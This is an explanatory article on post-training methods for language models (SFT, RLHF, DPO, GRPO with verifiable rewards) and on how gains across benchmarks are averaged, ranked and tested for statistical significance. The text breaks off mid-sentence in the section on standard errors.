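# Do Preference Optimisation and Reinforcement Learning Improve Language Models Across Many Benchmarks?

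## How language models are trained after pretraining, and how they are scored

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers first train it on a vast body of general text, a stage called pretraining. All later training is called post-training. It turns a model that continues text into one that answers questions, follows instructions and refuses some requests, and developers also use it to raise scores in mathematics and programming. Two kinds of method make up much of post-training. Preference optimisation trains a model on judgements of which of two or more answers is better. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains it on answers that a program can check. Both can raise the scores they target. It is harder to tell whether they improve a model across a wide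 set of tests, and the way they work gives some reason to expect mixed results.

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates what post-training changes by comparing two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, supplies George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and other stray web-page text. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built by post-training that same model, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops. Both models contained the fact, which fits what Lambert calls the elicitation view, that most of the ability is already in the pretrained model and later training draws it out. He thinks this view is becoming less accurate and probably holds only for lighter post-training, because developers now use so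 much computing power on reinforcement learning.

### Imitating example answers

The plainest kind of post-training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects prompts, each with a good answer, and trains the model to reproduce the answers. For a prompt $x$ and an example answer $y$ made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, training lowers

$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ stands for the model's probabilities and $\theta$ for its adjustable weights. Pretraining uses the same formula. What differs is the data, which now consists only of prompts with answers, and the fact that the sum skips the prompt's own tokens, so that the model learns to write answers and not questions.

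SFT shows the model one answer to copy, taken from an outside source, and never an answer to avoid. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies methods by where the training text comes from. Off-policy methods use text from outside, while on-policy methods use text that the current model has just produced. ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for the model's probabilities.) Outside text can introduce behaviour that the model would hardly ever reach alone. Training on its own text corrects the model in the situations it actually gets into, including when it makes mistakes.

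### Learning from preferences

Most people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. OpenAI researchers made use of this in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They collected human comparisons of answers, used them as the reward signal for fine-tuning GPT-3, and called the result InstructGPT. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

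It needs a reward model, usually a copy of the SFT model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Write $y_w$ for the answer the judge preferred, $y_l$ for the one the judge rejected, and $r_\phi(x,y)$ for the reward model's score. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of preferring $y_w$ depends only on the difference between the scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

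Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and an answer that scores one point higher than another has about a 73% chance of being preferred. Training minimises the average of $-\log$ of the probability given to the preferred answer over the collected comparisons. The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself, and adding a constant to every answer's score would change no prediction.

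The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score well, without letting it wander too far:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's own sampled answers. The second is a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen reference model that is normally the SFT model from which the run began. Researchers also use this divergence to predict how much a model forgets. A large $\beta$ keeps the model close to its starting point, and a small one lets it move further to increase reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: the reward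 model is accurate only for answers like those it saw in training, and without the penalty the language model may produce only a few high-scoring answers.

Maximising this objective takes a good deal of machinery. The standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), samples answers during training and scores them, and it usually needs yet another network to predict how much reward to expect. Rafailov and colleagues found a way round most of this, which they named direct preference optimisation (DPO). They start from a known fact about the objective, that its exact solution for a given reward $r$ is

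$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big).$$

In words, the ideal model takes the reference probabilities and tilts them towards high reward. $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to one, and nobody can compute it in practice, because it sums over every possible answer. But one can turn the equation round and solve for the reward:

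$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that contains no reward model at all. For any answer $y$, take the ratio of its probability under the model in training to its probability under the reference, and write $\Delta_\theta(y)$ for the logarithm of that ratio. The loss is then

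$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\Delta_\theta(y_w) - \Delta_\theta(y_l)\big]\Big)\Big].$$

The logarithm $\Delta_\theta(y_w)$ measures how much more probable the preferred answer has become since training began, and $\Delta_\theta(y_l)$ measures the same for the rejected answer. The loss falls as $\Delta_\theta(y_w)$ rises relative to $\Delta_\theta(y_l)$. As in RLHF, $\beta$ sets how strongly the new model is kept close to the reference model. In the gradient, each pair also has a weight, which is close to 1 when the model ranks the rejected answer far above the preferred one and close to 0 when it already ranks them correctly, so training concentrates on the pairs the model still gets wrong.

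At the start of training, the model and the reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, about 0.69. If $\beta = 0.1$ and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss drops to about 0.63. It would drop by the same amount if the preferred answer became half as probable and the rejected one an eighth as probable, because the gap between the logarithms would be the same.

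Lambert writes that DPO often lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected answer, but lowers the rejected one's by more. Some researchers suspect that the lost probability goes to answers that appear nowhere in the training data. Lambert adds that nobody knows well how much this matters in practice. If it does matter, this is one way preference training could affect benchmark scores that nobody meant to change.

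The original evidence for DPO came from Rafailov and colleagues, who tested models of up to 6 billion parameters on controlling the sentiment of text, summarisation and single-turn dialogue. They found that DPO did as well as PPO-based RLHF or better. These tests measured how well a method satisfies preferences, so they don't show how DPO affects a model's ability to do algebra.

### Learning from answers that a program can check

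A short program, called a verifier, can check the answers to many questions without any judgement of taste. If the prompt asks for the sum of all primes below 20, the verifier extracts the final number from the answer and compares it with 77. If the prompt asks for a function that returns Fibonacci numbers, the verifier runs the function on a few inputs and checks the outputs. The reward is typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), though the idea of rewarding correct answers is much older. In the primes example, the reward depends only on the final number, so a muddled derivation that reaches 77 gets the same reward as a clean one.

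A reward of 0 or 1 still has to become a change in the model's weights. The most popular recipe is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question the current model writes a group of $G$ answers, and each answer receives a reward $r_i$. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each, which says how much better or worse that answer did than its companions:

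$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with mean 0.25 and standard deviation 0.433. The correct answer gets an advantage of $(1-0.25)/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each wrong answer gets $(0-0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. The update makes the tokens of the correct answer more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change a token's probability further once it has moved a set fraction in the desired direction from its value when the model wrote the answer. This method uses the group mean in place of PPO's extra network.

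If all four answers are correct, or all four are wrong, each reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. Lambert reports that many developers therefore filter their questions before training and keep those that the starting model solves, for example, 20 to 80% of the time. So, at least on a given question, RLVR can strengthen only what the model already gets right occasionally.

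Dividing by the standard deviation is optional and disputed. Without it, the advantages in the example would be +0.75 and −0.25. The effect can be much larger in groups of 64, the size *DeepSeekMath* used. If one answer in 64 is correct, its advantage is about 7.9 with the division and 0.98 without. Dividing therefore adds weight to questions that the model almost always fails, and equally to those it almost always passes. Critics call this a bias. Lambert replies that a single success on a hard question may be exactly the signal to keep.

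GRPO is a method for turning rewards into model updates, while RLVR refers to the source of the rewards, and either can be used without the other. *DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO, used scores from a trained reward model. Its objective also included a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.04. According to Lambert, many later teams dropped the penalty for long reasoning runs because a verifier is harder to exploit than a reward model and they wanted the model to explore more freely. Without it, no term in the objective keeps the model close to its starting point, and the objective doesn't measure performance on subjects outside the training questions.

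### The order of the stages

The usual sequence is SFT, then a preference stage, then RLVR. InstructGPT, which came before RLVR, was trained with SFT and then with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Lambert and colleagues settled on SFT, DPO and a fairly small RLVR run, and others have since applied this order to several families of open models.

This recipe is far from universal. DeepSeek R1, the model that made RLVR famous, began with SFT on more than 100,000 worked reasoning samples and went straight to large-scale RLVR. Its developers then sampled answers from the resulting model, kept the good ones, and used about 800,000 of them for a second round of SFT. They used preferences only in the final stage, which was reinforcement learning with both verifiable rewards and reward models. More recently, Kimi K3's developers trained nine specialist models and DeepSeek V4's developers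 trained more than ten. Both teams then used their specialists as teachers to train a single final model. Lambert, who documents all of these recipes, finds that they have grown more varied over time.

Any single method is harder to judge because its gain depends on the training that came before it. A gain from RLVR after DPO is measured against a model already trained on preferences. If the same RLVR is run directly on a pretrained model, the model also has to learn the question-and-answer format, so we would expect a larger gain, but it would be weaker evidence of better reasoning.

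### The tests

Developers measure the results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with fixed scoring rules. Seven common benchmarks cover most of the kinds in use.

| Kind | Benchmark | What the model has to do | How the answer is scored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge | MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school level to professional exams | Share of correct choices |
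| Mathematics | GSM8K | Solve grade-school word problems | Match with the known number |
| Mathematics | AIME | Solve problems from a hard American school competition | Match with a whole number from 0 to 999 |
| Code | LiveCodeBench | Write programs for recent contest problems | Tests run on the program |
| Instruction following | IFEval | Obey conditions on the form of the answer | A program checks each condition |
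| Judged chat | AlpacaEval 2 | Answer open-ended requests | A language model compares the answer with one from a fixed rival; the score is the win rate, adjusted for length |
| Safety | HarmBench | Refuse requests for harmful help | A classifier decides whether the model complied |

A typical IFEval condition, in the wording of Lambert and colleagues, is "your answer should contain exactly 3 paragraphs". The benchmark does not measure the quality of those paragraphs. A model that refused every request would score perfectly on HarmBench, so developers often add tests made of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

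Some of the scoring methods resemble the training methods. GSM8K, AIME and IFEval score answers in much the way a verifier rewards them, and the judge in AlpacaEval 2 does roughly what a reward model does. Each training method should therefore do well on the benchmarks whose scoring resembles its training signal. MMLU and HarmBench less clearly favour any one method, although MMLU answers are easy to verify and preference data often includes safety judgements.

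Scores also depend on how many attempts the model gets. Developers usually sample answers with some randomness, so the same model may solve a problem on one try and miss it on the next. The measure pass@1 is the chance that a single sampled answer is correct, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ samples is. If each independent sample is correct with probability $p$, then for that question

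$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k,$$

and the benchmark's score is the average over its questions.

Pass@1 and pass@10 can move in opposite directions. If a benchmark has two questions, and a model solves the first in 50% of attempts and the second in 10%, its pass@1 is 30% and its pass@10 is about 83%. If training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to 2%, pass@1 rises to 46%, but pass@10 falls to about 59% because the model is now much less likely to solve the harder question even once in ten attempts.

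The first GRPO experiments gave a milder result in the same direction. *DeepSeekMath* compared a 7-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. Training raised the accuracy of a majority vote over $K$ samples but did not raise pass@K. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning had made the correct answer more likely to be the model's top answer, but had probably not expanded what the model could do. The result concerns one small model and two benchmarks whose training questions were used in the run, so it does not show whether larger runs would behave the same way. It is still a reason to check which measure a reported gain uses. Lambert and colleagues, for instance, score the programming benchmark HumanEval at pass@10, so their figures are not comparable with pass@1 figures.

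### What "better overall" leaves open

Whether method M improves a model overall depends on the baseline and the tests. The natural baseline is the starting checkpoint, which is the model just before M was applied. A developer may instead compare against the pretrained model, which credits M with gains from SFT, or against a rival's model trained on different data. A model trained on word problems should do well on GSM8K, but that score is little evidence of its ability in law, Spanish or even geometry.

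An overall score also depends on how the results are averaged. Counting each benchmark equally gives the 30 problems in a year's two AIME papers the same weight as the roughly 14,000 questions of MMLU, while counting each question equally leaves AIME with almost no effect on the average. Both averages are uncertain, because one lucky answer on a 30-problem test adds more than three percentage points to that test's score, and a second training run with different random numbers might have produced a different model. Finally, the developer has to report what, if anything, got worse. The average can rise while safety, knowledge or the chance of solving a hard problem in ten tries falls, and it can't show a loss on a benchmark that nobody ran.

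## What it means to improve on average

When a developer reports that a training method "improves performance across benchmarks", the phrase can stand for at least four different claims. Let $\Delta_b$ be the change in score on benchmark $b$, in percentage points, from the starting checkpoint to the trained model. Let $n_b$ be the number of questions in that benchmark and $B$ the number of benchmarks. The claims are:

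- a higher macro-average, in which each benchmark counts equally: $\frac{1}{B}\sum_b \Delta_b > 0$
- a higher pooled average, in which each question counts equally: $\sum_b n_b\Delta_b \,/\, \sum_b n_b > 0$
- no regression on any benchmark: $\Delta_b \ge 0$ for every $b$
- no regression beyond a stated limit $L$: $\Delta_b \ge -L$ for every $b$

The next table applies them to two invented models, A and B, which started from the same checkpoint. The limit is 2 points.

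| | Questions | Starting checkpoint | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge | 8,000 | 70 | 68 | 73 |
| Word problems | 1,400 | 60 | 66 | 61 |
| Instruction following | 500 | 80 | 79 | 68 |
| Competition mathematics | 100 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Higher macro-average? | | 55.0 | yes (60.8) | no (53.0) |
| Higher pooled average? | | 68.5 | no (67.9) | yes (70.4) |
| No regression? | | | no | no |
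| No regression beyond 2 points? | | | yes | no |

The developers of A and B can truthfully announce gains of almost 6 and almost 2 points respectively, and each can also truthfully say that the other's training made the model worse. Competition mathematics has only 100 of the 10,000 questions but a quarter of the weight in the macro-average, and it accounts for 5 of A's 5.75 points. Knowledge has 80% of the questions, so in the pooled average A's small loss there outweighs all its gains, and A answers 61 fewer questions correctly than the starting checkpoint did.

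The strictest claim is that no benchmark score falls. If that holds and at least one score rises, both averages must rise, and so must any other average with positive weights. But the claim gets harder to satisfy with every benchmark a developer adds, because scores vary from run to run. If training had no real effect, and each of 15 scores was equally likely to come out slightly higher or slightly lower, the chance that none would fall is about 1 in 33,000. A developer who runs more benchmarks is therefore more likely to find a regression than one who runs fewer, even if their models are equally good.

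A claim that no benchmark score fell by more than a stated limit allows for small losses, but it is weak by itself, since a model that lost one point on every benchmark would pass with a limit of two. The developer also has to choose the limit before seeing the results. The same limit allows a larger relative loss when the starting score is low, since two points is 20% of a score of 10 but only 2.5% of a score of 80.

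Published work mixes these claims. *MMVistaReason* (2026), on models that reason about images as well as text, reports that reinforcement learning on a mixture of subjects raised the overall average from 70.8 to 71.3 in a 4-billion-parameter model and from 72.3 to 73.2 in a 9-billion-parameter one. It also reports "local negative transfer", meaning that the training made the model worse in places. A rival method, in which several specialist models teach one student model, matched or beat training on the mixture on all 15 benchmarks. This is a no-regression claim relative to another trained model, so a score could meet it and still be below the starting checkpoint's.

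Pooled averages are also used, and they can weight benchmarks in surprising ways. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) weight each benchmark's change in accuracy by its number of problems times the number of runs. They ran AIME 2024 sixteen times and MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, once, so AIME's 30 problems count as 480, almost as much as all of MATH-500. Running a short test sixteen times is a sensible way to get a steadier score, but under this formula it also gives the test sixteen times the weight.

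### Points, percentages and ranks

So far we have measured change in percentage points. Many papers instead report relative gain, which is the change divided by the starting score. The two averages can have opposite signs. If one score rises from 10 to 14 and another falls from 80 to 72, the mean change is −2 points, but the mean relative change is +15%, because the first score rose by 40% and the second fell by 10%. Relative gain gives more weight to changes on benchmarks where the model started near zero, and it is undefined where the model started at zero.

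Measuring the relative reduction in errors instead reverses the bias. A rise from 90 to 95 is a relative gain of less than 6%, yet it halves the number of errors. A rise from 10 to 15 is a relative gain of 50% but removes less than 6% of the errors. We can't determine by arithmetic which of these five-point gains is the bigger improvement. *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, urges caution about using benchmarks as rulers for this sort of reason, but allows that the steps may, by luck, be ones we would weight equally anyway.

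Ranks record only which model did better, so they don't depend on each benchmark's units, but a 1-point gain counts as much as a 12-point loss. Model B beat the starting checkpoint on two benchmarks, tied on one and lost on one, so a count of wins and losses favours it even though its macro-average fell.

With three or more models, combining ranks by majority vote can fail to produce an order. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, used public results to rank language models by accuracy, speed and length of output in each of the 57 subjects of MMLU. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two, so a majority vote produces a cycle instead of an order. They found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

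Averaging the ranks removes the cycles, and so does the mean win rate, a common leaderboard score that produces the same order. But with either method, the order of two models can depend on a third. In world history, Claude 3 Opus ranked third of 15 models by average rank, ahead of GPT-3.5. When the researchers added Llama 2, Claude 3 Opus dropped to fifth, behind GPT-3.5, although neither model's scores had changed. Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude's speed rank by one place and left GPT-3.5's unchanged. Such flips occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects.

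No other voting rule can fix this in general. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with three or more options, no rule that accepts every possible set of rankings can also produce a consistent order, respect unanimous preferences, ignore third options when comparing two, and keep any single voter from deciding everything. Gordienko and colleagues reply that real measures don't produce every possible set of rankings. In 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they examined, the rankings in all 57 subjects had a structure that lets majority voting work. Cycles are probably also rarer when the rankings come from accuracy scores on different benchmarks, which tend to agree more than accuracy and speed do. Averaging scores avoids Arrow's problem because it uses the size of each difference, but it treats a point on one benchmark as equal to a point on another.

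### The Transferability Index

A measure from recent research shows how much can depend on the unit. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained models on mathematics alone and wanted to know how much of the improvement carried over to other tasks. For a group of benchmarks $G$ with starting scores $s_b$ and final scores $s'_b$, they take the mean relative gain,

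$$g_G = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{b\in G}\frac{s'_b - s_b}{s_b},$$

and define the Transferability Index of a non-mathematical group as $100 \times g_G / g_{\text{math}}$. An index of 100 means that the group improved, in relative terms, as much as mathematics did. A negative index means that it got worse while mathematics improved.

For their model trained by reinforcement learning, the index for "non-reasoning" tasks is 29.3. These are the scores behind it:

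| Group | Benchmark | Before | After | Relative gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 55.7 | +328.5% |
| Mathematics | AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 38.0 | +308.6% |
| Mathematics | MATH-500 | 60.4 | 87.8 | +45.4% |
| Mathematics | OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 33.8 | +21.1% |
| Non-reasoning | CoQA (questions in a conversation about a text) | 10.0 | 28.2 | +182.0% |
| Non-reasoning | MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 74.0 | +9.3% |
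| Non-reasoning | IFEval (instruction following) | 69.2 | 70.0 | +1.2% |
| Non-reasoning | HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 40.7 | +14.0% |

The mean relative gain is 175.9% in mathematics and 51.6% in the non-reasoning group. The published index of 29.3 is the second figure as a percentage of the first. CoQA accounts for 88% of the non-reasoning gain, mainly because its starting score was only 10. The other three benchmarks have a mean gain of 8.16%, which would give an index of about 4.6.

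The result is less dramatic when measured in points. The four non-reasoning scores rose by 7.6 points on average, or by 4.0 without CoQA, and none fell. This supports the finding that the training did no visible harm on these four tasks, but it is not enough to establish what share of the mathematical improvement carried over.

The index for "other reasoning" has the same weakness. One planning benchmark, ACPBench, rose from 10.7 to 65.4 and accounts for 87% of the relative gain. The index calculated from the table's entries is 83.9 (the paper prints 79.6), and it would be 15.0 without ACPBench. The printed average for this group, 60.0, is also wrong, since the mean of the four scores (57.7, 40.6, 65.4 and 40.2) is 51.0. The 60.0 is probably a slip, because the same table puts the model's average lead over the best supervised fine-tuning scores at 5.1 points, which fits 51.0 and not 60.0.

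Dividing by the mathematical gain also gives an extreme index to a model that learned little mathematics. Huan and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on worked solutions, one with long "thinking" passages and one without. By mean relative change, the thinking model lost 65% on the non-reasoning tasks and the other lost 45%. Yet their indices are −41.2 and −250.2, so the model that lost less looks six times worse, because its mathematics scores had risen by only 18%, against 157% for the thinking model. The same small denominator gives the non-thinking model an index of +741.5 for other reasoning, even though two of its four scores in that group fell.

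The oddest case is a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning. Its four non-reasoning scores averaged 24.7 both before and after training, yet its non-reasoning index is 76.1, which suggests strong transfer. Two of the scores rose and two fell, and the index is high because CoQA rose from 0.2 to 0.7, a relative gain of 250%. The model also scored zero on both AIME tests before and after training, so their relative gain is undefined. Dropping both tests from the mathematics group reproduces the published figure.

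### Reading the changes from the worst end

A researcher can sort the changes instead of reducing them to one number. In *CFA*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this with what they call the worst-$k$ curve. For each method, they order the benchmarks from the largest loss to the largest gain, then plot the mean of the $k$ worst changes for $k = 1, 2, 3$ and so on. The curve starts at the single worst change and ends at the ordinary mean over all benchmarks. They use relative changes, but the method works equally well in points. In the invented example, the curve for model A is −2, −1.5, +1, +5.75, and for model B it is −12, −6, −3.7, −2.

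Reporting each benchmark separately shows losses that gains elsewhere can hide in an average. In one run, the average change was +0.4%, but the score on a counting benchmark fell by 40.5%.

The curve can be criticised for comparing methods on different tests, since each method has its own worst benchmark. When Kumar and colleagues compared two methods trained on the same task, the methods shared a worst benchmark only 25% of the time. They defend the design because it applies the same rule to every method and judges each where it is weakest. A benchmark chosen in advance would miss damage elsewhere, and users want to know whether training destroyed any ability. They also point out that the full curve contains every change. If one method's curve is above another's at every $k$, anyone who dislikes large losses and counts the benchmarks equally should prefer the method with the higher curve.

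The proviso about counting benchmarks equally matters because A's curve is above B's at every $k$, even though B answers 255 more of the 10,000 questions correctly. The curve also omits the benchmarks' names, so a reader can't tell whether a model got worse at counting objects in a picture or at refusing dangerous requests. If the curve uses relative changes, it again exaggerates small changes in low scores, so a fall from 0.7 to 0.2 would appear as a 71% drop. The worst of ten noisy changes will usually be a fall even if training did no harm, so the left end of the curve needs an error estimate more than the average does.

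### A single scale of capability

A different approach is to treat all the benchmarks as imperfect measurements of one underlying quantity. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assume that model $m$ has a capability $C_m$ and benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$, and that

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function from the Bradley–Terry model. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$ says how quickly the score climbs as capability increases. They chose the values that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Only differences in capability mean anything, so they fixed the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

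This method deals with the unit problem by measuring improvement in capability rather than in points. Take a benchmark with a slope of 4 and a model whose capability rises by 0.1. If the model started level with the benchmark's difficulty, its score goes from 50% to about 60%. If it started one unit above, its score goes from 98.2% to 98.8%. Capability rises by the same amount in both cases, and the gain in points differs only because the model starts at a different place on the curve. The method can also compare models that have never taken the same tests, provided that results from enough other models link those tests.

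Epoch AI, the research group where most of the team works, publishes an updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. It requires at least four benchmark results per model and gives more weight to more informative benchmarks. A model's score can change when new results are added for other models.

A single scale leaves out specialisation. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, Claude models did better than their capability predicted, while several did worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models showed roughly the reverse. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can get a low index despite being very capable in its own field, and it publishes separate indices for areas such as mathematics and software.

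Even so, Ho and colleagues found that a single capability number accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results. This is evidence that abilities rise together across released models, but weaker evidence about a single stage of post-training. Much of the variation among the 179 models comes from size, data and year of release, which tend to raise all abilities together, whereas a run of reinforcement learning on mathematics changes one model in a targeted way. If such a run raised mathematics scores and lowered conversation scores, the fitted capability would be a compromise between them, and one would have to look at the prediction errors to see the opposing changes.

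Ho and colleagues also used the scale to test whether models do better on the benchmarks that developers optimise for. They counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of eight large developers had ever published a score on it. Using only benchmarks from 2024 or later, they estimated the models' capabilities once from nine optimised-for benchmarks and once from ten others. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the optimised-for set. They call this a sixth of a year of progress, though at their estimate of 0.55 units a year it is closer to a fifth. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps as large, with an average p-value of 0.22, so the result isn't statistically significant.

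Developers may still gain something by aiming at benchmarks. The test used only 19 benchmarks, publishing a score on a benchmark is only a loose sign of optimising for it, and the team avoided models heavily tuned to a particular benchmark when it collected the data. An average over many developers could also hide a large effect at one of them. Epoch AI itself mentions some evidence that the makers of open-weight models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively than others do.

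### Choosing the weights

Macro and pooled averages are both special cases of $\sum_b w_b \Delta_b$, where the weights $w_b$ add up to one. Choosing the weights is partly a judgement about what matters. A company that runs a mathematics tutor and a company that answers questions about benefits claims could reasonably pick different models from the same table of results. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) offers a way to rank systems according to their users' preferences. Another option is to sample tasks in proportion to some real activity. *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* gives the example of GDPval, which aims at a representative sample of knowledge work. This makes the weights less arbitrary, but choosing knowledge work as the activity to represent is still a judgement.

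Equal weighting is a choice too, and its effect depends on how people happened to group the questions into benchmarks. Ho and colleagues note that, in their own method, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves is much like doubling its weight. In computing the Transferability Index, Huan and colleagues count AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 as two of their four mathematics benchmarks. Merging them into a single 60-problem test raises the non-reasoning index from 29.3 to 40.0 without changing any answer.

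There is still a good case for a single average. A developer who has to release one checkpoint out of twenty needs some rule for choosing, and an average fixed in advance is harder to skew towards a preferred checkpoint than a discussion of forty separate scores. Averaging also reduces noise. If 16 benchmarks have equal and independent errors, their mean has a quarter of the error of any one of them, so it can detect a small general improvement that no single benchmark could. Refusing to average also involves a value judgement. A strict no-regression rule treats any real loss as more important than any gain, so it would reject a model that gained 20 points on nine benchmarks and really lost one point on the tenth.

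Gordienko and colleagues list several criticisms of the average from earlier research: a few outlying tasks can dominate it, it usually ignores cost, and it assumes that differences on every benchmark share a meaningful scale. The more serious problem for judging post-training is that gains on some benchmarks can offset losses on others, under a weighting that nobody may have considered. In *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared methods whose averages differed by at most 1.4 points and found a gap of 8.6 points on one benchmark, so the average is of little use to someone who depends on that benchmark's subject.

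A developer can avoid most of this conflict by fixing the average and the permitted loss before training, then publishing $\Delta_b$ for every benchmark. The developer can use the average to choose which checkpoint to release, and readers with other needs can apply their own weights. Readers can't reweight benchmarks the developer left out, so the choice of benchmarks is the part of the judgement hardest for others to undo.

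## Telling a real gain from chance

A model that scores 60 before training and 62 after it may have improved, or it may have been lucky. Chance enters a benchmark score in three places. The benchmark contains certain questions and not others that would have served equally well. The model's sampled answers differ from one run to the next. The trained model also depends on a training seed, the random starting value that fixes, for example, the order of the training data and, in reinforcement learning, which answers the model writes while it learns. More questions reduce the error from the choice of questions, more answers per question reduce the error from sampling, and only more training runs reduce the error from the seed. (Repetition is no help against errors that push scores one way, such as a scorer that misreads one model's answer format.)

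### The error of a single score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar questions. What we want to know is the model's average over the whole pool, and the benchmark score is an estimate of it. The standard error measures how far such an estimate typically lands from the true value. If the model gives one answer to each of $n$ independent questions and gets a share $p$ of them right, the standard error is

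$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If a model solves half of the 30 problems in one year's AIME, the standard error of its score is $\sqrt{0.25/30}$, or about 9 points. If it answers 88% of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions correctly, the standard error is about 0.9 points. An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score should contain the true value about 95% of the time. This interval runs from 32% to 68% for AIME and from 86.2% to 89.8% for GSM8K. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

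This figure combines the choice of questions with the sampling of answers. Let $x$ be the model's chance of getting a given question right. With $K$ sampled answers per question, the squared standard error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[x(1-x)]}{K}\right),$$

and only the second term shrinks as $K$ grows. In one of Miller's examples the chances range evenly from 0 to 1, which makes the two quantities 1/12 and 1/6. On a 30-question test, one answer per question then gives a standard error of 9.1 points and sixteen answers give 5.6. An unlimited number would still leave 5.3.

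Even though every model takes the same AIME, anyone who claims that training improved mathematics, and not just the score on 30 particular problems, has to count the error from the choice of questions. Wang (2025) accepts that this choice doesn't matter where those particular questions are all anyone cares about, as in a driving-theory test with a published question list, but in most other cases it does. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* gives the example of a hundred true-or-false questions and two models that always repeat their answers, one with 50 right and the other with 52. Every rerun would give the same scores, but another hundred questions could easily reverse the order.

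The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. MGSM contains 250 school problems, each in ten languages, and a model that fails a problem in French will probably fail it in German too. When Miller grouped the translations of each problem together, the standard error for one of Anthropic's models rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, the standard error tripled. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Solomon Messing that typical evaluation pipelines understate standard errors by 40 to 60%.

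### Averages and differences

If the benchmarks' errors are independent, the standard error of a macro-average over $B$ benchmarks is

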